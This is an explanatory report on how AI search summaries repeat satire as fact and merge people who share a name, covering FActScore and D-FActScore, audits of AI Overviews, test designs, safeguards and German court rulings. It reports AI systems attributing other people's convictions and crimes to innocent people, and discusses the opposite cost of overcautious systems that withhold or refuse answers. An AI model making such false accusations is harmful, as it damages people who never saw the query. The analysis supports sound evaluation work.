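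Google also describes the accuracy of its links in terms of support. According to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google's new documentation uses "corroboration" to mean citing and linking to pages that support the information in a response. The word usually implies confirmation by a second source, but in Google's sense a satirical article can corroborate a false claim that the summary took from that same article.

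### FActScore and biographies of two people

The best-known score of this kind is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the share of a text's claims that a chosen collection of sources supports:

FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ s(*a*, *C*)

Here *A* is the list of claims in the text *y*, |*A*| is the number of claims, and *C* is the collection. For each claim *a*, s(*a*, *C*) is 1 if the collection supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

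The score for satire depends heavily on the choice of *C*. If *C* is the set of pages that a summary cites, a joke repeated from one of them scores 1. If *C* is Wikipedia, as in Min and colleagues' work, advice to eat rocks would probably score 0, but so would most true statements about council charges in a small town, because Wikipedia doesn't cover them.

Changing the collection doesn't solve the problem with names. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that a biography can have a perfect FActScore and still describe a person who never existed. Their dataset, AmbigBio, contains 500 names chosen at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 people per name. For each name, a retrieval program found five 100-word passages, and a language model used them to write a biography with citations. The passages kept their article titles, such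 as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had a direct clue to which person each passage described.

Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of Dick Hanley the swimmer, but the death year comes from the article on another Dick Hanley, known for American football. The biography has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

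Another biography, which also scored 100%, mixed up three men called John Hemming. It began with the historian and explorer of the Amazon, then added a second man's school ("went on to study at Clapham Grammar School") and a third man's degree in mathematics and physics from Oxford.

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims by person. Two claims go in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge might think they describe the same individual. Each group *i* is then matched with the Wikipedia article that fits it best, *C*ᵢ, and only that article can support the group's claims:

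D-FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σᵢ Σ s(*a*, *C*ᵢ)

The inner sum is over the claims in group *i*, and the outer sum is over the groups. The Hemming biography reads as an account of one man, so all its claims form a single group. Its D-FActScore is 71%.

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns of the table come from their scores. The biographies averaged 21 claims. Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version, in which GPT-3.5 extracted and grouped the claims and ChatGPT verified them.

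| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic | People a reader would identify | People the claims describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 95.3% | 86.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 95.8% | 88.5% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the human evaluation, Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which helps a claim pass a support check, while Tulu was better at telling apart people with the same name. A developer who chose between the two models using FActScore alone would have picked the one that mixed people up more.

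ChatGPT's biographies described about as many people as a reader would identify, so ChatGPT mostly kept namesakes apart. Its D-FActScore was still 6.2 points below its FActScore, but some of that gap may not come from mix-ups. FActScore counts a claim as supported if any Wikipedia article supports it, while D-FActScore uses only the article about the matched person. A true claim that appears only in another article would therefore lower D-FActScore but not FActScore.

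Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on the number of people in 90% of the Llama and Tulu biographies and all of ChatGPT's. They agreed on 74% to 85% of the individual claims, depending on the model. Two fact-checkers reviewed only ten biographies per model, so the measure of agreement on the number of people is rough.

The automatic version ranked the models in the same order as the fact-checkers did, and its D-FActScores for individual biographies correlated well with theirs (0.75). But it underestimated the gap between the two scores. For Llama, it found a gap of 8.9 points where the fact-checkers found 16.4, so an audit that relied on it could miss nearly half of the problem.

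Chiang and Lee then ran the automatic version on all 500 names. Llama 2 70B scored 86.4% on D-FActScore, hardly better than the 86.0% of the much smaller Llama 2 13B. Showing the models sample biographies of people with shared names didn't reliably help either. Developers have replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly useful for showing that the two measures can disagree.

Another common measure, citation recall, is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages fully support them. Chiang and Lee argue that it has the same weakness because it also judges each sentence separately. Their own data couldn't show this clearly, because the models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%. A newer system with nearly perfect citations would be a better test.

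### Ten supported claims about two men

Suppose a summary about Tobias Fennimore contains ten claims. Six are true only of the surveyor and four only of the car dealer, and each man has an accurate page about him.

The FActScore is 100% (10/10). If the summary reads as an account of one man, all ten claims go in one group. The surveyor's page supports six of them and the dealer's page supports four, so the surveyor is the best match and the D-FActScore is 60% (6/10). If the summary makes clear that it describes two men, the claims form two groups, each matching its own page, and the D-FActScore is 100% ((6 + 4)/10).

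| Ten supported claims | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Six about the surveyor and four about the dealer, written as one man | 100% | 60% |
| The same ten claims, with the two men kept apart | 100% | 100% |
| Nine about the surveyor and the dealer's conviction, written as one man | 100% | 90% |
| All ten about the dealer, when the user asked about the surveyor | 100% | 100% |

The score works as intended in the first two rows. The third row shows a limit, because the score gives the conviction the same weight as the surveyor's year of qualification, even though the conviction is the only claim that could ruin him. When a summary mixes two men and every claim is true of one of them, the score can't fall below 50%, because the better match always accounts for at least half of the claims.

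The problem in the fourth row is more serious for search. D-FActScore matches a group of claims with whichever person fits best, who may not be the person the user asked about. It can detect a summary that combines two people, but not one that consistently describes the wrong person. To test the identity assumption, an evaluator must identify the right person before looking at the answer.

D-FActScore is also easiest to use for people with Wikipedia articles, because each article is already about one person. On the open web, an evaluator first has to sort the pages by person, which is the same record-linkage problem that the system being tested has to solve. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student whose LinkedIn profile has to be matched with the right list of publications.

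### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

Human reviewers can notice problems that a support check misses. In the EBU study with the BBC, journalists judged 2,709 answers to the same 30 news questions. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025.

The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%.

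Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Radio France's reviewer recognised the comedy segment in Gemini's answer about Elon Musk, which shows that people who know a source can catch satire. But the criteria had no separate category for satire. The same answer also had problems with its links, its quotation and its context, so it would have counted as having a significant issue even if every source had been serious. We therefore can't work out a rate for satire from the 45%.

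It provides even less evidence about mix-ups between people who share a name. The shared questions covered subjects such as Donald Trump's tariffs, Viktor Orbán and where Elon Musk comes from. A question about someone as well known as Orbán is unlikely to return another person's record by mistake.

### Where "one in nine" comes from

In November 2026, Petrova reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews was unverified. The figure comes from a study by Xu and colleagues that first appeared in May.

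From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google searches from the United States. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them, and 7,491 of these had claims and cited pages that the researchers could check. The checker's labels for the 98,020 claims were:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | 1,367 | 1.4% |
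| Incorrect | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Most of these claims were "Omitted", and a claim can be true even if the linked pages don't mention it, so 11.0% isn't the share of claims that were false.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The researchers didn't read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of the links. If those pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between the search and the check, so some correct claims looked wrong. But a human review of 100 overviews found that the first step had missed about one fact in six, and nobody checked those.

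Skipping social media would also have excluded the Reddit page behind the advice to put glue on pizza, one of the best-known jokes in an AI Overview.

If the researchers read a joke that a summary had repeated as fact, they would normally rate the claim "Clear", which would improve the result. The same is true of a namesake's conviction. The 89% of claims with support can therefore include both errors, and nothing in the study shows how many. Reducing the unsupported share from 11% to zero might not remove any of them.

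The choice of searches also makes these errors less likely to turn up. All the searches were trending, and just over half were about sport. But satire causes the most trouble in data voids, where there is little reliable information to find, and mix-ups probably do the most harm to people who are rarely in the news.

Citing more credible sites doesn't seem to fix even the errors the study did measure. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the credibility of the cited sites and the share of supported claims.

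### Audits with known answers and chosen topics

Another method is to ask questions with known answers and judge the answers without considering the links. Oumi, a company that makes an AI model for checking claims, did this for the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found that overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't verify rose from 37% to 56%.

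So the newer model was more accurate, but its links supported its answers less well. The rocks answer, by contrast, was wrong but, as Google (2024) pointed out, matched the source it linked to. A good audit therefore has to score truth and source support separately.

Oumi also reported that about half of the overviews contained something their sources didn't support. This is compatible with one claim in nine being unsupported, because each overview contains many claims. Xu and colleagues found an average of about 13 claims per overview, and 58% of the overviews they checked had at least one without support.

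According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors, and that the benchmark's questions didn't reflect what people search for. The last objection is also serious for satire and namesakes. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark in which every question has an official answer. Its writers presumably had a reliable source for each answer, which rules out most data voids.

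An audit published in September 2026 is closer to what is needed because it tested for one particular error. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre ran searches phrased as a believer in a conspiracy theory might phrase them. The overviews rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray chemicals. But on "15-minute cities", a planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control them, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

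The 12.5% applies only to searches of that kind on that topic. It is still more useful for fixing the problem than a general error rate, because a developer can repeat the searches after a change and see whether the figure falls. None of these audits measured how often overviews presented a joke as fact or merged two people.

### A test built from matched queries

To test for the two errors, a researcher could ask the same question several times and change one thing about the available pages. Any consistent difference between the answers would then come from that change. The table shows one possible design, using the invented examples.

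| Version | Question about the bench charge | Question about the Carlisle surveyor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Only the council's real list of charges | Only pages about the surveyor |
| Error made easier to avoid | Add the satirical article with its humour label | Add the dealer's court report with his trade and city |
| Error made harder to avoid | Add the same article without the label | Add the same report without those details |
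| Control | Add the same false claim in a sincere but mistaken article | Add the same report about a man with a different name |
| Opposite error | Replace the joke with a sincere report of an odd but real charge | Add a true page about the surveyor from when he worked in Leeds |

Another set should leave out the council's page, to reproduce a data void. A separate set should contain only the dealer's report, to test whether the model reports finding nothing about the surveyor.

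The controls help separate the possible causes of a wrong answer. The sincere but mistaken article is the neutral condition that *Reading with Intent* lacked. In the namesake test, if a model also attaches the report to the surveyor when the defendant has a different name, the shared name isn't the cause.

Each page needs two labels before the test begins. The first records whether the author meant the page literally. It should come from the author or publisher where possible, since readers often disagree with writers about sarcasm. The second uses a number instead of a name to identify the person the page describes. Invented people are the safest choice because the researchers know who is who and no real person can be accused of a crime.

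Graders should then record how each answer uses the added page. An answer is correct if it reports the bench charge as a joke and wrong if it reports it as council policy. For people who share a name, the five answer types in *AmbigDocs* are a useful start, but graders also need to know which person the user meant.

The test should also count errors of excess caution. A system that ignored every strange story would never repeat satire, but it would also reject strange stories that were true. It might refuse to explain an Onion article to someone who asked. A system that treated every change of town or job as a sign of a different person would avoid false merges, but it would mistake one surveyor for two people.

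Retrieval and writing need separate scores. The chance of repeating a joke is the chance that the satirical passage reaches the model, multiplied by the chance that the model then presents it as fact:

P(error) = P(passage retrieved) × P(error | passage retrieved)

Suppose one system retrieves a joke for 40% of queries and repeats it as fact in a quarter of those cases. Another retrieves one for 10% of queries and repeats it as fact every time. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the first has more to gain from better retrieval, and the second needs a model that recognises jokes. Researchers can measure the writing stage alone by giving every model the same passages.

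People outside Google can't easily do this with AI Overviews because they see the links but not the passages, and they can't remove a humour label from somebody else's website. Publishing test pages on the open web would be worse because the pages could soon turn up in real answers, as happened when Reddit users posted false stories for AI systems. To run the full test, researchers therefore need either Google's cooperation or their own search system with a private collection of pages.

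Outsiders can still search for known jokes and known pairs of namesakes, as long as they record the product, date and links. They should also repeat each search, because answers vary. The relevant sample size is the number of different jokes or people, because ten searches about the same joke aren't ten independent cases, and neither are the dozen or so claims in one overview.

### Why a clean random sample proves little

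Suppose an auditor checks 300 random answers and finds no mix-ups. If the true error rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A system that mixes people up in 1% of its answers would therefore pass about 4.9% of such audits (0.99³⁰⁰).

If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the highest error rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

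For harmful errors, 1% is far too high to be reassuring. Google reports more than 2 billion users of AI Overviews, according to Xu and colleagues. If each user saw one overview and one in 10,000 overviews contained a false merge, there would be at least 200,000 false merges. Yet a random sample the size of Xu and colleagues' 7,583 overviews would have a 47% chance of containing none. An auditor would need about 30,000 overviews for a 95% chance of including at least one, and someone would still have to recognise the error.

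A targeted sample needs far fewer searches. Suppose one search in 1,000 is about a person who shares a name with someone convicted of a crime, and the system merges the two in 10% of those cases. The overall error rate is the same, one in 10,000. But 300 searches about such people would produce around 30 errors, enough to estimate the 10% to within about 3.5 percentage points.

To turn that 10% into an overall rate, the auditor also has to know how common such searches are. Google can estimate this from its search logs, while outsiders mostly have to guess. Without that figure, a targeted test can compare two systems or track one over time, but it can't predict how often an ordinary user will see the error.

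The rule of three also applies to the opposite errors. A satire filter that accepts all 300 sincere pages in a test could still reject 1% of sincere pages in use. If one page in 10,000 is a joke that would otherwise reach an answer as fact, a filter that catches every joke but rejects 1% of sincere pages would discard about 100 good pages for each joke it stops. The test may therefore need many more sincere pages than jokes.

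## Safeguards and what each one costs

A search company can intervene at four points: when the system decides whether to write a summary, when it selects pages, when it gives passages to the model, and when the model writes. The measures with the fewest drawbacks act at the last two points. In experiments by Reichman and colleagues, telling the model to consider intent, tagging sarcastic passages and rewriting them in neutral prose all gave small or uneven gains. Stronger measures remove material or withhold answers, so they also lose some good answers.

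### Google's limits on satire and forums

After the rocks and glue answers of May 2024, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries so that they wouldn't trigger an overview. It also limited satire and humour among the sources and cut back on user-written content that could offer misleading advice.

Google published no figures on how well these changes worked. In its post, it did report content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful, obscene or similar overviews and would probably not include a factual error such as a false record for roundabouts.

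Some fiction still gets past the limits. The Cwmbran joke reached an overview in April 2025, and SCP horror stories did in June 2026. Nobody outside Google knows how many jokes the limits stop, so these cases don't show that the limits are useless.

The query filter suits the rocks case because the question is absurd. It would not help someone who asks about Port Ellery's bench charge, a sensible question to which the only available answer is a joke. Limiting forums has a more obvious drawback. A thread may contain the only account by someone who has repaired a particular boiler, and a system that avoids forums to exclude the glue joke would miss that account too.

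### Lists and labels

The system can check a list of satirical outlets when it selects pages. Google News has long had something similar. As of May 2024, publishers could apply a "Satire" label to a whole domain (Google's example was The Onion) or to one section of a site. Google treated the labels as hints that its algorithms could ignore, and it told publishers with several types of content to leave the site-wide label empty. These labels were for Google News, so they may play no part in AI Overviews.

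A list of satire sites would catch nearly everything on The Onion's own site, but it would miss ResFrac's copy of an Onion article, because a geological software company doesn't belong on such a list. It would also miss April Fools' stories on sites like Cwmbran Life, which publishes real news all year and so shouldn't be listed. A section label wouldn't help either if the prank ran among the ordinary stories. Comedy from a broadcaster such as Radio France is easier to catch if the broadcaster labels it and keeps it in a separate section.

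A label on each article would solve the April Fools' problem. Dan Brickley (2012) suggested one for schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to software. A friend of his had shared an invented story about the politician Mitt Romney after a quick search made it look real. The site's disclaimer was on a separate page, and the story's code described it only as an "Article".

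Brickley proposed a type called "SatiricalArticle" but doubted that it would catch on. Satirical sites presumably get much of their traffic from people who share shocking "news", and a label that slowed this would lose them readers. Others in the discussion thought a new type was unnecessary, since publishers could use the existing "genre" field or a simple flag.

Schema.org lists *SatiricalArticle* among its pending terms, for articles "unlikely to be literally true". IPTC, the news industry's standards body, has a genre code for the same purpose, *Satire* (2020). Publishers therefore have the vocabulary to label satire, but may lack a reason to use it.

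According to Lead Stories' *Satire Policy*, which explains how the fact-checking site treats jokes, Facebook reduces the distribution of stories that fact-checkers rate false. Publishers therefore care whether a story is rated "false" or "satire", and hoaxers have a motive to call their work satire. This mislabeling does little harm in a search summary, because the summary shouldn't present either satire or a hoax as fact. Publishers who want to fool readers are a bigger problem, and Lead Stories notes that some disclaimers are hidden on purpose.

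Labels also get lost when people copy the material. Schema.org has a separate rating for satirical images and videos, *SatireOrParodyContent*. Under its definition, reshares without the relevant context are more likely to count as "missing context". Even if Ben Black had labelled his roundabout story perfectly, the driving-lessons site would still have repeated the claim without the label.

Excluding every page labelled as satire would prevent the model from summarizing an Onion article for someone who wants to know what it was about. It would be better to let the model read the article along with its label and describe it as satire.

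### Keeping the outlet and date with each passage

A system could attach the outlet, section, headline, date and any humour label to each passage before the model reads it. In the Port Ellery example, this would restore the warning that retrieval had removed. At 30 words per passage, labelling ten passages would add only 300 words to the model's input.

The evidence for this is indirect. Zhu and colleagues changed how often GPT-5.5 adopted a false claim by changing only the word in front of it. But in Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, o3 used a story from a fan fiction site almost every time there was no other source, even though its input showed where the story came from. Source details therefore seem likely to help a model choose between a joke and a serious page, but less likely to make it decline when it has only the joke.

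If a local site publishes five stories on 1 April and one is a prank, a rule that rejects everything from that day loses four true stories to block one joke. The date works better as a reason to check further, for instance by looking for a correction the site published later. But this approach still misses a copy of the prank that another site publishes on 2 April.

### Independent confirmation

Another safeguard, applied after retrieval, is to repeat a surprising claim only if a second source reports it independently. This works well against jokes because a joke normally has one author. It does much less against mix-ups, because if a summary confuses a man with a namesake who was put on trial, a second report of the trial will also be about the namesake.

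The system has to remove copies before it counts sources, and comparing web addresses isn't enough. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) describes a program that collects a named expert's public work and turns it into a file for AI agents. The program removes records with duplicate addresses, then ranks ideas by how many of the remaining records contain them. Kassis warns that this misses syndicated copies, mirror sites and two records of the same talk, so the count doesn't prove that several independent sources support an idea.

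Comparing the text of pages would catch word-for-word copies but could miss rewritten claims. Details that only one author could have supplied, such as Black's invented figure and quotation, are a better sign of copying. Pages that share such details and add no original information should count as one report.

Requiring a second source for each story excludes the most true stories in places with few news outlets. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 local stories include 10 jokes, and that a second outlet independently covers one in ten of the 990 true ones. A two-source rule would stop all 10 jokes but also drop 891 true stories, about 89 for each joke. It would drop a much smaller share of national news because many outlets cover it. In a town with one newspaper, the rule could exclude a real council decision, even though a summary might be most useful there.

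Searching for the organisation that would know is often better than searching for a second newspaper. Port Ellery council publishes its charges, and Guinness World Records keeps its own list. One page from either is better evidence than three news sites. If no such page exists, the summary can name its single source and note that the search found no confirmation. This keeps true local stories that only one outlet has reported, but some readers will still believe a satirical one.

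### Sorting pages by person

To avoid mixing up people who share a name, a system can group the retrieved pages by person before writing the summary, then give the model only the group about the person the user means. This remedy follows most directly from record-linkage theory, and it prevents false merges if the groups are right.

The best evidence comes from GPTKB 2.0, the database in which Hu and colleagues found few errors among items with the same name. In a further test, an automated judge rated 92.8% of sampled facts as true when it was given a short description of the subject, and 80.0% when it was not. Each page in a group should therefore keep a description such as "car dealer, Exeter".

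Their website also shows the candidates the model considered for each entry and the prompt it received. A search company with records like these could respond to a complaint by finding and reversing the decision that treated two people as one. Deleting bad answers one at a time is less reliable, as Jeffery Battle found when the false text about him kept returning.

Grouping only the pages that share a name may not be enough. In September 2026, a court in Aachen, Germany, dealt with an AI Mode answer that attributed another man's legal troubles to a doctor. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) attributes the error to the fact that both men had left posts as university professors. Neither that article nor *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, by the German lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026), reports that they shared a name. To prevent such errors, a system would have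 to check the subject of every page, including pages that don't contain the name in the query.

Grouping can't correct a mistake about someone's role, either. Forrester recalls a 2024 case in which Microsoft's Copilot accused a German court reporter of crimes he had only written about. The pages named the right man, but as their author.

Careful grouping causes more false splits. If the surveyor once worked in Leeds, a strict system may put his Leeds page in a separate group and leave half his career out of the answer.

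Identifiers can distinguish some people who share a name. Wikidata gives each of its entries a number, and researchers can register for an ORCID, a personal number that stays with them when they change jobs. If the academic register and the publication database had both contained ORCIDs, those numbers could have separated the two Davide Rossis in Bologna without any analysis of references.

But newspapers don't print a defendant's Wikidata number, so the system still faces the original problem of deciding which number goes with the name. Many people have no number. In a sample of 1,000 entries from GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% were not in Wikidata, even though the entries came from a language model's existing knowledge. A program that links names to entries therefore needs a "no match" option, which theirs has. Without one, it would attach an unknown Tobias Fennimore to whichever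 entry looked closest.

### Asking which person the user means

Before Mimeo, a program released in September 2026, collects anything, it runs one web search and uses a language model to judge whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user picks one from a list. If nobody is there to choose, the program stops instead of guessing and prints the option the operator must add to specify the person. Kassis explains that silently combining an economist and a basketball coach who share a name would produce the wrong file.

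The check adds one search and one model call. That is a small addition for mimeo, which averaged about 38 model calls and seven minutes per file in eight logged runs, but search engine users would notice it more because they expect an answer at once.

Mimeo's name check looks for notable people, so it may miss two obscure people who share a name. Choosing the right person at the start also doesn't guarantee that every page found later is about that person. Mimeo compares quotations with its stored sources and removed 13.2% of them in the logged runs, but Kassis points out that a match doesn't show that the source is about the right person. His experiments test how the finished files affect an agent, not how often the name check is correct.

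There is better evidence that asking the user helps. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 deliberate ambiguities. In some steps, several people or things fitted the same description, while other steps depended on an unstated version or a false premise. At any step, a model could search, answer or ask a simulated user.

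On 146 ambiguous steps, models that searched and then asked for clarification got 93.4% right on average. Those that guessed immediately got 56.5%, and those that kept searching before they guessed got 51.9%. More searching can turn up more candidates without showing which one the user means.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of asking the user. The models chose when to ask, so the groups may have faced different steps. Another language model also played the user and supplied a clue written in advance to resolve the ambiguity. A real user may not have such a clue. For example, a homeowner who has only a surveyor's name and telephone number may not know whether he is 44.

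Models also produce too few clarifying questions. When Tao and colleagues added a prompt that warned of possible ambiguity, the average F-score for detecting it rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of questions with a correct final answer rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Without the prompt, Qwen3.6-Max produced almost no clarifying questions, though the few it did produce were among the best.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also rarely asked for clarification. Most could recognise ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, often 60% to 80% of the time, but nearly always answered when simply asked to answer. Even the Claude models requested clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages made these requests even rarer, which is a bad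 sign for search summaries because they always involve such passages.

An engineer could make the ambiguity check a separate step, as Kassis did. But the models in Su and Cardie's study also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so a system that asked for clarification whenever the check flagged a question would annoy people who had been clear.

### Listing each person separately

A system that can't ask which person the user means can still describe each one under a separate heading when it writes the summary. Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 do this in the *AmbigDocs* tests. Separate headings suit a user who types only a name.

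In a Munich dispute, two publishers complained to Google about AI Overviews that tied them to fraud. According to the judgment reproduced by PPC Land (2026), searches for a company's name with the word "scam" meanwhile produced other summaries stating that the company should not be confused with a "dubious" firm. Google's system could evidently tell the two firms apart at least some of the time.

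Even a correct warning can harm the innocent person. Someone looking up the Carlisle surveyor would learn that another Tobias Fennimore had pleaded guilty to fraud, and might remember only the name and the crime.

### When to join two records

All these measures for namesakes need some standard for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Let *p* be the probability that two records describe the same person. If the system joins them and they belong to different people, the cost is C_merge. If it keeps them apart and they belong to one person, the cost is C_split. The expected costs are:

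cost of joining = (1 − *p*) × C_merge

cost of keeping apart = *p* × C_split

Joining is better when (1 − *p*) × C_merge is less than *p* × C_split. Rearranged, the rule is:

join only if *p* > C_merge / (C_merge + C_split)

If a false merge is 99 times as harmful as a false split, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 0.99. The page with a matching name and region had a probability of 0.92, which is below it. If the harm of one false split counts as 1, using the page has an expected harm of 0.08 × 99, or 7.92, while leaving it out has an expected harm of 0.92.

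The costs depend on the claim as well as the page. The ratios below are invented.

| What the page would add | Cost of a false merge relative to a false split | Threshold | Use a page with *p* = 0.92? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He plays for a cricket club | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| He used to work for another firm | 9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| He has a fraud conviction | 99 | 0.99 | No |

At such a high threshold, small modelling errors matter. Adding the right age to that page gave a match probability of 0.998 if the calculation treated name and region as independent, and 0.96 if it didn't. A threshold of 0.90 would accept the page in both cases, but 0.99 would accept it only if they were treated as independent. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore lead the summary to attribute someone else's conviction to the person being searched for.

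A third choice is to ask the user. Suppose that a question settles the matter and is half as bad as a false split. Asking is then the best option whenever *p* is between 0.5 and about 0.995. Below that range the system should keep the records apart, and above it the system can join them. Fellegi and Sunter's theory also has two thresholds with a doubtful region between them, but there a clerk, rather than the user, resolves the doubtful cases.

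Under this rule, the summary leaves out convictions reported on pages with a probability of 0.92, though about 92 in 100 such pages describe the right person. For every 100 pages, this protects about eight people from a false accusation but hides about 92 true ones. A homeowner about to hire someone convicted of fraud might reasonably object. The formula can't determine whether 99 is the right ratio, and somebody hiring a childminder may want a lower one.

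### Who pays for a false merge

The ratio also depends on whose losses the search company counts. The user bears the risk when a summary omits a real conviction, but when a summary wrongly attributes a conviction to someone, most of the harm falls on that person, who didn't type the query and may never see the answer.

Suppose the company bears all the harm of a false split, because users find its answers thin, but only 1% of the harm of a false merge. For the company, a false merge is then 0.99 times as bad as a false split, instead of 99 times as bad, and its threshold for publishing a match falls from 0.99 to about 0.50. It would publish the 0.92 match, which would be sensible given only the harm it bears itself.

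The doctor in Aachen had to do much of the work of contesting the error himself. According to Pfitzer, a colleague alerted him on 28 August 2026 to AI Mode's answer to a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from duties. The answer gave a detailed account of a suspension, a criminal conviction and employment lawsuits, none of which concerned him. He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake, but Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's formal demand on 15 September also failed, and searches with other terms produced similar text.

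Forrester reports that on 24 September the court ordered Google to stop spreading three versions of the answer or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The judges could confirm the mix-up from the court's own records. They issued the emergency order without first hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

The Munich publishers also had trouble getting a correction. According to PPC Land's copy of the judgment, Google told them it could not process their emailed complaint and pointed them to another way of filing a request. They resubmitted the complaint through an online form, and Google then asked for more information. On 28 May the court barred Google from claiming that one of the publishers ran scams or had links to the other companies, again with fines of up to €250,000 (LG München I, 2026).

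Google also had to pay 80% of the legal costs, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. A spokesperson responded that the company invested heavily to make the "vast majority" of overviews accurate. Even if so, high average accuracy does little to help the few people whom the inaccurate overviews accuse of crimes.

Rulings like these shift some of the cost back to the company, which should raise its threshold. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), German courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are converging on similar liability under different laws. Forrester is more cautious, noting that a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as a new search result format, not as Google's own statements, in a trademark case where the summary had repeated its sources accurately. Google announced an appeal against the Munich ruling but then settled, so no higher court has resolved the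 disagreement.

Liability may also make companies too cautious. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. No data supports this prediction yet, but liability does give companies a reason to leave those names out. A small firm with a common name could avoid false accusations but also disappear from the answers.

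### Withholding the answer

The most drastic safeguard is to show no summary. This works against both errors, and the system doesn't have to identify which one is involved. Google already does this for some subjects. In 2024 it said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter, and it added restrictions for queries where overviews had not proved helpful. Searches for Ashley MacIsaac's name stopped producing an AI biography after his concert was cancelled.

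Withholding summaries may make search less useful. Google reported in a 2024 post that people are more satisfied with results that include overviews and ask longer questions, though it gave no figures. A user who gets no summary must open several pages and compare them, but those pages still have the mastheads, dates and opening paragraphs that a summary tends to omit. Withholding the summary therefore makes a search engine only modestly less useful, while a chatbot that declines to answer may leave the user with nothing.

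Blocking summaries for every risky query would still be too broad. Shared names are so common in medical research that blocking summaries for them would remove most AI-written biographies of researchers in the field. Blocking only the queries people complain about is too narrow, as the Aachen doctor found when different search terms brought back similar accusations.

A system can instead withhold a single claim. It could report that Tobias Fennimore has worked as a surveyor in Carlisle since 2009 and omit the fraud case unless the evidence passes the higher threshold. For satire, it could give the council's published charges and leave out the benches. The user still gets an answer, but can't tell that anything is missing. A note that the search also found an unverified criminal record would be more open, but it would again link the surveyor's name to the accusation.
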